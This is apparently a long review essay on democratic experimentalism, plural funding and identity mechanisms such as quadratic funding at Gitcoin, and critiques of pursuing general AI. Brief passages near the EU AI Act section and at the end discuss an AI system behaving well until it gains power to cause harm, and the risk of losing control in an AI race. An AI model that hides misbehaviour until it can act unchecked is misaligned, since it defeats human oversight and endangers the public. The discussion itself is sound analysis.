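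Much therefore depends on the reports. Ralston argues that Dorf and Sabel neglect the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that much useful knowledge is never written down, and that they underestimate how strategically people behave. A bus driver may know things that no form covers, and officials in a town with bad figures have a reason to make them look better. Sabel and Simon acknowledge that managers can turn reporting into surveillance and that people learn to game measures, as when teachers teach to the test. Revising the measures helps only if somebody notices the gaming.

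Inequality is a harder problem. Critics say that rich people will dominate local experiments and that poor places need money first. Dorf and Sabel reply that poor Chicago neighbourhoods ran new community policing bodies as well as wealthy ones did. This evidence is encouraging but comes from one city, and they admit that their full answer is "no more than a credo".

The Brazilian legal theorist Roberto Unger, whom Dorf and Sabel thank, had used the phrase "democratic experimentalism" two years earlier for a more ambitious project. In *What Should Legal Analysis Become?*, Unger (1996) set it against "institutional fetishism", the belief that democracy and the market each have one natural form. He wanted to experiment with the existing order itself, including property and the constitution, whereas Dorf and Sabel's towns try out different ways of providing services within it. Anyone who cites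 democratic experimentalism should therefore specify which version they mean.

### Why include everyone in the inquiry?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) gives a more general defence of Dewey's approach, comparing it with two other explanations of how democracies might reach good decisions. The Marquis de Condorcet's theorem shows that if 101 voters each have a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two options, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But the theorem doesn't account for how voters might benefit from knowing different things or talking to one another. Hong and Page's theorem about diverse problem-solvers accounts for the benefit of knowing different things but, like Condorcet's, doesn't cover what happens when a policy turns out badly.

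Anderson thought Dewey's model did better because it includes diversity, discussion and feedback. Elections, protests and a free press let people report that a policy has failed and give officials a reason to change it.

Her main example came from the economist Bina Agarwal's research on community forestry in India and Nepal. Many of the groups managing local forests largely excluded women, although women gathered much of the firewood. Men closed forests without providing another source of fuel, so women had to walk further or break the rules. The groups also lost the women's knowledge of the forest. The trees might still grow back, so a study that measured only the forest could count such a group as a success. In *Does Dewey have an "epistemic argument" for democracy?*, Festenstein finds a similar concern running through Dewey's writings, that hierarchy and class division distort what a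 society knows about itself.

Anderson explains how a democracy can correct its mistakes, but the argument does not show that democracies usually do so faster or better than markets or courts.

### Who reviews the institutions?

In *The Priority of Democracy* (2011), the political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson defend democracy while accepting that markets, courts or bureaucracies may be better at many particular jobs. But each of these institutions works well only under certain conditions. A market, for example, needs real competition and buyers who know what they are getting, and trading alone does not restore these conditions when they lapse. People therefore need some way to decide which institution should do which job, monitor how it performs and replace it if necessary.

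Knight and Johnson argue that democracy should have priority in this second-order task, because it lets people challenge the arrangements that affect them and makes the defenders of those arrangements respond. People can also use democratic argument to criticize and change democracy itself. For this to work, everyone needs a roughly equal opportunity to influence decisions, which takes education and money as well as a vote.

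Someone must have the authority to remove a failing institution from its role, which is a problem for anyone who wants many institutions with none in charge. If a union, a regulator and a company all check one another, and two of them conclude that the third is failing, their complaints alone cannot remove it. A democratic body could keep only this power of review and leave ordinary decisions to dozens of institutions. But if one such body covered the whole world and nobody could defy it, it would probably meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

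Audrey Tang's hope for coordination "without a permanent apex" therefore requires another way to review institutions. Several democracies could each review those within their own territory, as countries do now, but dealing with harms that cross borders would then depend on their agreement. Knight and Johnson make a strong case that somebody must review institutions, but a weaker case that there must be a single reviewer.

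### Is Dewey's ideal itself plural?

The philosopher Robert Talisse argues that Deweyan democracy is too narrow for a diverse society. Dewey saw democracy as a way of life that helps people grow. Growth meant, roughly, that each experience leaves people better able to learn from later ones. Talisse starts from John Rawls's claim that free people who reason carefully will still disagree about what makes a life good. Some of them can reasonably reject growth as an ideal, such as a monk who values obedience to a settled truth above continual revision. If a state designs its schools and laws to promote growth, it uses the power of all its citizens to impose an ideal that some of them reasonably reject. Talisse concluded in *A Pragmatist Philosophy of Democracy* (2007) that a Deweyan state would be oppressive.

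Talisse's alternative, which he also defends in *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory*, draws on Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism. Anyone who believes something takes it to be true, and so has reason to want access to evidence and objections. Democracy protects that access, which gives even people with opposed ideals a reason to support it.

Defenders of Dewey can reply that growth has no fixed destination, so a monk can grow as a monk. This helps only a little, since the monk may object to open-endedness itself. His defenders can also say that Dewey meant to spread his ideal by persuasion, but he wanted schools to practise it, and children have little choice about attending. Caleb Clanton and Andrew Forcehimes gave a sharper reply in 2009, arguing that people can reasonably reject Peirce's account of belief too, so Talisse's theory fails his own test.

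The simplest solution is to keep the inquiry and drop the ideal of growth. The monk also wants clean water, so he can support a system that finds which town supplies it best. Dorf and Sabel lose some of this advantage when they add that we "become most truly ourselves" by seeing what we do through the eyes of others, a claim the monk could also reject.

### Experimentalism and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act partly resembles Dorf and Sabel's design. National authorities enforce its rules on high-risk systems, while a European AI Office and a board with a member from each member state coordinate the authorities' work. The Act also sets up regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. National authorities must report what they learn from the sandboxes to the AI Office and the board.

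In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) draws on later work by Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin to argue that experimentalism describes the EU AI Act's influence abroad better than the "Brussels effect" does. Many commentators expect a Brussels effect, in which companies adopt EU rules worldwide because following one set is cheaper. Crum argues that the EU and other governments cooperate more than they compete. This interpretation concerns how governments deal with one another and leaves open whether the Act makes AI safer.

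Experimentalism fits AI least well where one failure could be irreversible. Dorf and Sabel deliberately made it hard to stop a trial "simply by imagining possible harms", which is reasonable for bus routes but dangerous for a system that might cause a catastrophe. Their example of nuclear power is more suitable. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded an institute that analyses dangerous disruptions before they become disasters, inspects every plant, and ranks the plants at a yearly meeting of chief executives. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by 80 percent between 1980 and 1990.

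The institute shares its findings with the federal regulator but does not release its reports to the public, which Dorf and Sabel thought was too secretive. An AI regulator could copy the inspections and publish more of the results. But the method relies on small failures to warn of large ones, and an AI system that behaved well until it had the power to do serious harm would give no such warning.

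## Social circles turned into formulas, 2019 to 2025

Ronald Breiger's table only recorded which people belonged to which groups. From 2019, Glen Weyl and several collaborators designed systems that use such records. One would use people's ties to check who they are, another uses them to divide grant money, and a third would use them to choose what appears in a social media feed. The grant formula has been used the most, and had helped distribute about $4 million by 2025.

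### Vouching for a stranger

Most digital identity systems either depend on a central issuer, such as a government, or leave each person in sole charge of their own credentials. In *Verifying Identity as a Social Intersection*, Immorlica, Jackson and Weyl (2019) observe that offline, by contrast, knowledge of a person's identity is spread among the people around them. Parents know their child's date of birth, for example, and other people know other things about the child. The people who know a fact could therefore vouch for it.

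*Intersectional Social Data* (Weyl, Young and Geiger, 2019) describes a possible system in which each person keeps a digital journal of facts about themselves and a list of who else holds a copy of each fact. They also give everyone they know a trust score, roughly the amount they would be willing to lend that person. In the paper's running example, phones record where their owners go and, if both sides agree, who was nearby.

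Suppose Malik wants to prove to Bea where he was last weekend. If Bea trusts Malik enough, she can take his word for it. Otherwise the system looks for chains of trust that lead from her to people who were with him. A chain carries only as much trust as its weakest link. If Bea trusts Carl at 40 and Carl trusts one witness at 10, that chain carries 10. If she trusts Emil at 15 and Emil trusts another witness at 30, that chain carries 15. Together they give her 25. If she requires 20 to accept the claim, she needs both chains.

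Chains add up like this only if they don't share a weak link. If Bea can reach the witnesses only through Carl, and trusts him at 12, her total is 12 however many witnesses he knows. This is a good practical reason to want crossing circles, because ten colleagues from one office may all reach Bea through the same person, while a colleague, a cousin and a neighbour probably reach her by separate routes.

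While Bea relies on Malik's claim, she freezes the trust she used so nobody can use it twice. If the claim proves true, the trust returns with a little extra. If it proves false, she cancels that trust, and the people she had trusted cancel their trust in whoever misled them, and so on down the chain, with no need for a central judge.

The same records could show that an online voter is a real person who has registered only once. An election organizer would ask each voter to confirm where they were at 50 of 70 random moments in the past decade. A person who registered twice would give the same places under both registrations, and an invented person would have no witnesses.

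Weyl, Young and Geiger seem wrong to think that the 50 answers would tell the organizer almost nothing about the voter. A voter who spends half their time at home would have been there at about 35 of the 70 moments. Even if they left out 20 of those, they would still have to name their home 15 times. A voter who lives alone and sleeps eight hours a night with no witness would lose about 23 of the 70 moments, leaving 47, already fewer than the 50 needed. Immorlica and colleagues want to limit what the organizer learns by using a Bloom filter, which tests whether an item is probably on a list without storing the list itself. That may well help with privacy, but it can't supply witnesses for people whom nobody saw.

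The location test was only an illustration, and the proposal allows for other kinds of facts. The proposal owes little to Simmel. The abstract of the 2019 paper credits ideas from cryptography and economics and doesn't mention him. *Plurality*'s chapter *Identity and Personhood* makes the link explicitly but briefly, invoking Simmel while discussing an earlier thesis by the researcher danah boyd on people's different "facets" online.

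### Why quadratic funding counts friends twice

People tend to give too little to public goods such as free software, because each donor bears the full cost of a gift and gets only a fraction of the benefit. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, Zoë Hitzig and Weyl proposed a remedy in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). If donors give a project the amounts *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the project receives

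*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

and a sponsor pays the difference between *F* and what the donors gave. One person's $100 brings a project $100, whereas $1 from each of 100 people brings it $10,000.

The formula uses roots and a square so that selfish donors still bring a project to the right amount of funding. If *S* is the sum of the roots, one more dollar from donor *i* raises the project's funding by about *S*/√*c*ᵢ dollars. A selfish donor stops giving when the last dollar is worth exactly a dollar to them, which happens when each extra dollar of funding is worth √*c*ᵢ/*S* to them. These fractions add up to 1 across all donors, so one more dollar of funding would be worth exactly a dollar to everyone together, which means the project has the right amount.

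The proof assumes that donors care only about themselves. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) shows that even a little sympathy between donors makes the formula overspend. If two friends both use a piece of software, each gives partly for the other's sake, and the formula counts the same benefit twice. When the sponsor's fund is fixed, the excess reduces the funding for other projects. In the paper's example, two people want one project and one person wants another, but that person has many friends who donate to it out of loyalty. With enough friends, the second project receives almost the whole fund.

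Fraud exploits the same weakness in quadratic funding. If two people each give $1,000 to a fake project, it receives $4,000, which they can split. The 2018 paper called collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding, because measures against it can also discourage people from building communities.

### Discounting people who act together

Buterin responded in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* by looking at donors two at a time. The sponsor's payment in quadratic funding is a sum over pairs, with each pair adding 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ). Buterin multiplies each pair's amount by *M*/(*M* + *T*), where *T* measures how much the two have given to the same projects and *M* is a number the organizer sets. The more two people give to the same projects, the smaller the fraction of that amount the sponsor pays. No pair can extract more than 2*M*, however much they give.

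A reader objected that this would penalize people who all care about climate change and so support the same projects. The reply was that close groups need less help because they can already cooperate through means such as social pressure or taxes, and that climate projects attract people from many backgrounds anyway. This answer is reasonable for a family or a town, but less convincing for scattered strangers who simply agree, because they have no such means of raising money.

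Another approach starts with groups. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, summarize their 2022 paper, which tested several earlier proposals against a technical definition of collusion. Buterin's discount and a simpler scheme called Cluster Match both failed. Under a third scheme, a donation could fail to raise the project's funding at all. Their own Connection-Oriented Cluster Match passed several versions of the test.

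The basic idea behind the group-based formulas is to pool the money within each group before taking roots. In a simplified case, four donors give a project $1 each:

| How the donors are connected | Calculation | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Not at all | (√1 + √1 + √1 + √1)² | $16 | $12 |
| Two separate groups of two | (√2 + √2)² | $8 | $4 |
| One group of four | (√4)² | $4 | $0 |

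Buterin's formula needs no list of groups. If *M* is 1 and the four contributors have no other project in common, their project receives $10. If all four have also given $1 to each of the same nine other projects, it receives about $5.09.

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen point out that the mathematics cannot distinguish "good" natural coordination from "bad" planned coordination. It treats four neighbours who have discussed their street's needs the same as four accounts run by one fraudster. This is awkward for plural technology, which is meant to encourage cooperation within groups as well as between them.

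### When the groups overlap

The table's two groups have no members in common, but Simmel's social circles overlap. The later formula that Miller, Weyl and Kanich describe handles overlap by comparing groups two at a time and ignoring anyone who belongs to both. It also divides each person's weight among their groups, so that joining more groups doesn't multiply their influence.

Suppose Rosa and Sven sing in a choir, while Tom and Uma belong to a union. Each gives $1, and the project receives $8, as before. Now Sven joins the union too. The formula excludes him when it compares the two groups, leaving Rosa's $1 on one side and Tom and Uma's $2 on the other. The sponsor pays 2 × √(1 × 2), or $2.83, and the project receives $6.83. If Sven had given nothing, the project would have received $5.83, so the sponsor adds nothing to match his dollar.

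Sven is the only person who connects the choir with the union, yet his support counts least when the formula compares the two, which is odd for a formula inspired by crossing circles. The reasoning is that he might be giving out of sympathy with either group, so his gift is weak evidence that the two agree independently. With more groups in the calculation, he would count again whenever the formula compared one of his groups with a group he hadn't joined. Even so, the formula rewards agreement between people who are far apart more than the people who bring them together.

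### Real money at Gitcoin

Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods. Its funding rounds usually have a fixed pot of $50,000 to $200,000, so Gitcoin scales the formula's results to fit. Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight volunteers who managed rounds. Six complained that ordinary quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". One said some teams were better at marketing than at building anything.

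The first group-based version tried at Gitcoin had a strong guarantee against large groups. It took an extra square root of a donation whenever the donor had even an indirect tie to the group on the other side of the comparison, so a $100 gift counted as $10. But nearly everyone had such a tie to everyone else, so the formula shrank almost every donation and spread the money very evenly. People at Gitcoin couldn't see how good projects could get ahead. The designers gave up the guarantee and adopted the milder rule that ignores only people who belong to both groups.

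Finding groups to put into the formula was also difficult. Gitcoin looked at public blockchain records of events people had attended and organizations they had joined, but only about 20 percent of donors had such records. It then tried grouping donors by the exact set of projects they supported. Conspirators could evade this grouping by each adding small gifts to a different set of projects, which made them look unconnected. In the end, Gitcoin treated the donors to each project as a group and weighted each donor's membership by the share of their giving that went to that project.

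Under the final choice, everyone who gives to a project belongs to that project's group, so only their other gifts can set them apart. A donor who supports a single project therefore attracts no match, and neither do two donors who support exactly the same projects when the formula compares them with each other. One manager liked that this encouraged people to support several projects. Another complained that it penalized people who had seen the same projects produce results and had independently reached the same conclusion. These donors might never have met, unlike the members of a guild or a choir.

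Round managers could choose the old formula, the new one or a blend of the two. Between late 2023 and the 2025 paper, 32 of 38 rounds used the new formula or a blend, distributing about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The paper's adoption rate of 89 percent matches the share of money; the share of rounds was 84 percent. All eight managers thought the new formula distributed money better. Half of them worried that it would discourage participation, because donors had enjoyed seeing $1 attract as much as $100 in matching funds and the new formula gave projects less reason to recruit supporters.

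Managers' willingness to keep using the formula is evidence that it met a need, but eight people's opinions cannot show whether the projects it favoured went on to do more good. One author also worked part-time at Gitcoin during some of the design and research. Miller, Weyl and Kanich also ran simulations with 25 donors in five groups. The new formula came at least as close to the best level of funding as quadratic funding or ordinary donations did, even when the donors' sympathies did not follow group lines. But the simulated donors could not lie about their groups, and they funded only one project, from a potentially unlimited pot.

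Summer of Protocols' *Plurality in Practice* notes that voting and funding designs of this kind have had little experimental testing. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) presents its design as a framework for public decisions in general, including decisions about AI alignment, though a few dozen software funding rounds are little evidence for such broad use.

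### A feed with labels

The proposal for social media draws on Simmel much more openly. *Prosocial Media* (2025), by Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues including Audrey Tang and Divya Siddarth, argues that platforms use people's social ties to choose posts but hide those ties from readers. A reader may then mistake one small group's favourite post for general opinion.

One proposal is to model society as a hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join any number of people. This picture of society comes from Simmel's 1908 chapter. Unlike Breiger's multiplied tables, a hypergraph distinguishes three friends who meet only in pairs from three who sing in the same choir.

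To find the communities, a platform could use the groups people say they belong to, the accounts they follow, the posts they like, or AI analysis of what they watch and write. The paper holds that a community depends on common knowledge: its members believe something, know that the others believe it, know that the others know this, and so on. A platform can't observe this directly, so it has to use stand-ins like these, and the paper warns against taking them at face value.

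Each post would carry a label showing how a community has received it. A *bridging* post is one that people accept across the community's main divisions. A *balancing* post represents one side of a dispute and links to the other sides. The same post might be popular among Republicans but disputed among Americans as a whole, and an American Republican would see both labels. The distinction comes from the Hutchins Commission, an American inquiry that in 1947 asked the press to separate shared facts from opinion and to represent society's groups fairly.

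A post's score in a community depends on how much interest it attracts there and on how well it bridges or balances. The platform then weights the score by how devoted the reader is to that community and by how much influence the community has paid for. Suppose a reader is equally devoted to her parish and her union, and two posts are competing for her attention:

| | Score in the parish | Score in the union | Share of attention, equal weights | Share if the parish doubles its weight |
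|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Post A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 50% | 59% |
| Post B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 50% | 41% |

(The full formula also includes a score for the reader herself, which this example leaves out.)

Communities would pay for a subscription or accept advertising instead, and individual readers could do the same. People whose posts score well in a community would earn money or standing there, and could spend that standing to find a first audience for new posts. A church might therefore pay to promote posts that both its liberal and conservative members accept.

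Attention may go to communities with money. The paper proposes that platforms support poor and newly forming communities until they can pay for themselves, and argues that platforms would have a commercial reason to do so. That reason may hold for a growing professional network, but a platform has little to gain from a group that will never be able to pay.

*Prosocial Media* reports no trial of its design, which it calls "speculative and untested". The most similar systems in use are Polis, a discussion tool that Taiwan has used in public debates, and Community Notes on the platform X. Both look for statements that people accept across existing divides, but each works with a single audience or conversation, so neither tests overlapping communities or payments for bridging them. The paper suggests starting with small trials. A cultural platform such as TikTok could test labels alone, while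 a political one such as X could test both labels and ranking, and each would measure whether people misjudge one another's opinions less. A workplace platform could try the new ranking with one client organization. The paper also warns that strong social ties can serve bad ends, citing research that the Nazi party tended to consolidate power fastest in the parts of Germany where such ties were strongest.

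The design assumes that people will value posts that reconcile their communities because inner conflict is painful, an idea the authors attribute to Simmel. It leaves out his view that such conflict can also strengthen a person's sense of self. The design would still show readers which posts their own communities disagree about, but it treats this conflict as harmful.

### Putting a price on ties

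Miller, Weyl and Kanich quote Simmel accurately when they write that a person's groups form "a system of coordinates". But he used the coordinates to explain how a person comes to differ from everyone else, whereas their formula treats a shared coordinate as a sign that two people may favour each other, and pays less when they agree. Simmel did not think that belonging to the same group reliably made people favour each other. The better argument for the discount is that sympathy makes the original formula count benefits twice, which does not depend on Simmel's views.

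Reducing matching funds for people who share ties also gives them a reason to misreport those ties. If Sven leaves the union off his list, his project's funding rises from $6.83 to $8, although nobody has given more. Four friends who pass as strangers can turn $4 into $16. Miller, Weyl and Kanich acknowledge that people may not report their groups truthfully, and leave the problem for later work. Official records, such as a firm's list of departments, make lying harder, but people can still decline to join a voluntary group that would reduce their matching funds. In Simmel's account, modern associations helped make people individuals because they joined for their own reasons, and a financial penalty for joining interferes with that.

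Detecting people who hide their ties requires a reliable record of who belongs to which groups, and anyone who holds that record can identify and watch the people in it. Weyl and his co-authors respond to this risk in several ways. *Intersectional Social Data* describes a system with no central file, so an investigator would have to ask members of several communities, much as the police appeal for witnesses. The identity chapter in *Plurality* adds that people rarely mind what their friends know about them, and that privacy mainly means keeping information in the setting where they shared it. *Prosocial Media* suggests that the platform could analyse the data itself, release only totals and let people hide their membership in one community from another.

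These replies work best for identity, where a witness can confirm one fact without seeing any others. They work less well for funding, because the formula has to compare everybody's memberships at once. The main version of the feed requires people to trust the platform with all the data, which critics of social media already object to. In another version, communities would keep their own data and exchange only totals, though its designers expect it to be harder to build and to do somewhat less.

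Shared control over facts can hurt people whose communities can't or won't vouch for them. *Intersectional Social Data* gives effective "sovereignty" over a fact to the community that shares it, which makes it harder for one member to expose another. But a woman who has left a strict religious sect might need the people she left to confirm her age or schooling. The identity chapter in *Plurality* opens with an invented refugee, Mulu, whose phone provides praise from 76 sources for the schools she built and 41 signed testimonials to her character. An official admits her and her daughters. A refugee whose witnesses were dead or hostile would have far less evidence, though she might need asylum more.

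Somebody also has to decide which groups count. At Gitcoin, the designers and the platform decided, mostly by ruling out options they had no usable data for. *Prosocial Media* proposes that an algorithm detect communities and that the platform judge who may represent them. A city's government could speak for the city, but a protest movement such as #MeToo would stay on a register until somebody claimed it. Members could vote to replace their representative, though the threshold would be high enough to resist brief pressure campaigns.

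Weyl's broader reply to people who dislike official lists of groups, such as Lebanon's allocation of public offices by religion, is to recognize many more divisions and use network algorithms to handle the complexity. That would help new groups gain recognition, but it leaves a lot of power with whoever defines the groups for the algorithm. Suppose 100 farmers and 100 nurses each give $1 to their own group's project. If the algorithm sorts the farmers into organic and conventional growers, 50 of each, and puts all the nurses in one union, the simple pooled formula gives the farmers' project $200 and the nurses' project $100.

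## The case against a single general intelligence, since 2021

Formulas that reward agreement between groups are worth building only if groups should keep making decisions. If one machine could work out the best answer for everyone, asking it would be simpler. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Weyl, Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues argued that trying to build such a machine is wasteful and dangerous.

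### Three commitments and their replacements

Siddarth and colleagues took their target from the mission statements of leading companies. OpenAI wanted "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wanted to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In outline, the argument against them runs:

1. The leading companies want machines that surpass people across the board and do so without human help.
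2. Measuring machines against people steers money towards replacing workers, when tools that gave workers new things to do would be worth more.
3. Intelligence belongs to groups and cultures more than to separate minds, so a machine built to work alone will pursue what its designers measure at the expense of what they want.
4. The project puts vast resources under a few engineers, who cannot know enough about other people's lives to direct them well.
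5. Better approaches already exist, such as the personal computer, the internet and Wikipedia.

"How AI Fails Us" (2021) concluded that researchers and funders should move from general intelligence to many different projects. It proposed complementarity, participation and mutualism in place of competition with humans, autonomy and centralization. Complementary technology adds to what people and institutions already do, participation means that people help set a technology's goals, and mutualism means that many separate approaches build on one another. Communities whose data trained a model would have a say in its use and share the revenue, and companies would report how their products shift wealth and power.

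The case against AI that competes with humans relies on labour economics. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had estimated that automation explained 50 to 70 percent of the rise in American wage inequality over recent decades. But the paper acknowledges that most of that automation did not use what people now call AI. The paper's main example of complementary technology is AlphaFold, which helps medical researchers by predicting the structure of proteins. DeepMind built AlphaFold while aiming at general intelligence, so that aim evidently did not prevent the company from building complementary tools.

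On centralization, the paper compares OpenAI with Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in one year, and about 150 people worked there. The authors estimate that this ratio of money to staff roughly matched Gosplan's in 1975. The comparison shows how few people directed the money, though Gosplan directed a country's economy and OpenAI was spending an investor's funds.

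### Is intelligence social?

Siddarth and colleagues support their view of intelligence with research on cultural evolution. Anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly while they lacked institutions for sharing and remembering what they had learned. Siddarth and colleagues cite Dewey only in a footnote on this subject, where they call him a psychologist and credit him with showing that people's motives and basic reasoning arise from their dealings with others.

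The paper describes Dewey's psychology fairly, but his theory of publics would have been more useful for its argument that people affected by a technology should help decide its goals. The paper uses "polycentric" once, to describe how digital commons such as Wikipedia govern themselves, and lists neither Ostrom nor Simmel among its sources. Its repeated attacks on central planning also fit awkwardly with Dewey, who wanted a planned economy in the 1930s, provided that people could keep revising the plan.

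Language models owe their abilities to society. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare these models to markets and bureaucracies. A model compresses an enormous body of human writing, much as a price compresses what thousands of producers know into one number. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

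A mind that learned everything from others can still work alone. A mathematician who has spent years in libraries and seminars can shut her door and prove a theorem. The social origin of intelligence therefore doesn't show that an autonomous machine will perform badly, much less who should control one.

Farrell and colleagues also argued that large models were no more agents than library catalogues were. This claim has dated quickly, since a year later Evans and colleagues described AI agents that copy themselves, hand out parts of a task and combine the results. James Evans co-wrote both papers and the one from 2021.

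### Optimizing what is easy to count

Siddarth and colleagues expect autonomous systems to suffer from Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to become misleading once somebody optimizes it. They say Facebook's systems helped to fuel a genocide in Myanmar by maximizing engagement, such as clicks. They don't accept the profit motive as the explanation, because engagement correlates badly with whether customers are satisfied or intend to come back, which makes it a poor guide even to profit. Companies optimized it because it was easy to measure.

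This is a good argument against crude measures, but it doesn't depend on having a single optimizer. If ten towns rank their schools by test scores, teachers in all ten will teach to the test. Having different measures in use, and somebody with the power to change them, helps more than having many optimizers. A single optimizer is worse mainly because its mistakes reach everyone and leave no unaffected place for comparison.

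Greater intelligence may not solve the problem that people change their behaviour in response to a system. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that when employers screen applicants by algorithm, candidates change their CVs to suit it. The more a system exploits a pattern, the more reason people have to break it. A more capable system could try to predict their reactions, but people would then react to the predictions.

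Trivedi and colleagues add that a decision nobody can challenge lacks legitimacy even when it is correct. This objection would therefore hold even if better AI weakened their argument about prediction.

### Weyl's five principles

In February 2022, two months after the joint paper, Weyl published his own case for pluralism. Its five principles are recognition of groups, subsidiarity (leaving each matter to the group it mainly concerns), neutrality, cooperation across diversity, and adaptation. The US Senate is an example of recognition because it gives every state equal weight regardless of population.

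Weyl applies the same principles to knowledge. Economics and sociology start from incompatible assumptions, and he would rather have them cooperate on particular problems than merge into one theory.

The principles can conflict. If a factory poisons a village's river, subsidiarity is a reason to give the villagers a large say, but cooperation across diversity would mean discounting their votes because the villagers are so alike.

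### Why five people can be worth a thousand

Weyl gives seven arguments for cooperation across diversity, and the statistical one is the clearest. An invented example shows how it works. A city asks people to estimate how much money a new tram line would save. Each estimate contains a personal error, typically $20 million, and an error that the person shares with the rest of their group, typically $10 million, because they all read the same newspaper. ("Typically" here means the standard deviation.)

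Averaging many estimates removes personal errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If *k* groups each supply *m* people, the groups err independently, and the typical error is $10 million for a group's shared error and $20 million for each person's own, then the typical error of the average is √(10²/*k* + 20²/(*km*)) million dollars.

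| Whom the city asks | Typical error of the average |
|---|---:|
| One person | $22.4 million |
| 1,000 people from one group | $10.0 million |
| 500 people from each of two groups | $7.1 million |
| 100 people from each of ten groups | $3.2 million |
| Five people, each from a different group | $10.0 million |

Five people from different groups are as good a guide as a thousand from the same one, but only if the groups have separate sources of information. If a national broadcaster misled all ten groups by another $10 million, the average of the thousand people spread across them would typically be wrong by $10.5 million.

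The argument also applies only to questions that have a right answer. If two rival parties agree to tax a third group heavily, their agreement is evidence of a shared interest, not of a good policy. Weyl thinks people who disagree about which groups have the best judgement could still agree on which groups tend to err together. That seems plausible for political parties, but less so for groups that few outsiders know.

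Weyl's other arguments come from fields such as voting theory and network security. One uses Lionel Penrose's finding that a bloc of 100 people who always vote together is as likely to decide the outcome as 10,000 people who vote independently, because independent votes mostly cancel out. Weyl finds it encouraging that arguments from so many fields reach the same conclusion. But nearly all his arguments start by assuming that people are linked by social ties rather than independent, so by his own reasoning, the agreement among the arguments should count for less than it seems to.

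He also foresaw that discounting social ties would encourage people to hide them, but he answered that people value their standing in a group too much to give it up. That may be true of a church or a profession, but a person can leave a group off an online form without losing any standing among its members.

In his notes, Weyl describes the line of thought he shares with Simmel and Dewey as progressive and pragmatist, and includes W. E. B. Du Bois, Iris Marion Young and Deva Woodly in it. Simmel's aristocratic politics make him an odd fit. Weyl says he focuses less exclusively than many of these thinkers on the divisions that today's American left links to historical injustice. That contrast is very unlikely to apply to Simmel, who died in 1918, or Dewey, who died in 1952.

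Weyl also wants formal rules, acceptable to nearly everyone, for deciding which divisions matter most. In this he departs from Simmel, who proposed no such rules, and from Dewey, who expected people to discover through inquiry which consequences needed their attention.

### After the Riemann hypothesis

Siddarth and colleagues (2021) were wrong to call the pursuit of general AI unproductive. They doubted that general intelligence was even a meaningful goal and stressed that different tasks may need very different structures. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's general-purpose model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean,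 a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that every step was valid.

The proof was a collaboration, which fits the paper's ideal of complementarity. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Claude came from the kind of research that the paper argued funders should move away from.

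In Lichtenberg's *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), published before the Riemann proof, Acemoglu praised AI's mathematical work and rejected the view that models are "stochastic parrots" that merely produce plausible text. He still wants to redirect AI towards making workers more effective, and doubts that liberal democracy could survive if more than half of people lost their jobs. These views are consistent because what AI can do is a separate question from whom it should serve.

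The 2021 paper's argument about power has become stronger, because the owners of general AI gain far more influence if it works than if it fails. Farrell and colleagues add that concentrated ownership may let companies keep the benefits at the expense of the people whose writing the models learned from. The paper's claim that pursuing general AI *necessarily* centralizes authority goes too far, though. By 2025, one public leaderboard listed more than 2,000 language models, so control of the technology need not rest with one company.

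The argument about values also still holds. Mathematics suits optimization unusually well because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and a computer can check it. Nobody has a similar test for a good housing policy. Even in this case, mathematicians could know from the test that the hypothesis was true before they understood why, because Alpöge released his code without a paper to explain it.

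The argument about local knowledge is weaker than it was. Siddarth and colleagues wrote that Soviet planners could not perceive or act on all the details they needed, but an AI system can process far more detail than a planning office could. They also argued that optimizing most important goals is impossible, because describing a student's preferences among possible course schedules for even one semester can take more storage than all the computers on Earth have. But students choose their courses without writing out such a description, and a machine also only has to find a good schedule.

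More computing power cannot supply facts that nobody has recorded or that people hide from decision-makers. Farrell and colleagues point out that models are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data. A village with an unusual river might therefore get poor advice from a system that gives most villages good advice.

### Would many powers race?

Competition between AI developers could become a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials may accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. It compares several powers taking this risk to "global Russian roulette". If five powers each ran an independent 10 percent risk, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one lost control.

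Rivals may also restrain themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

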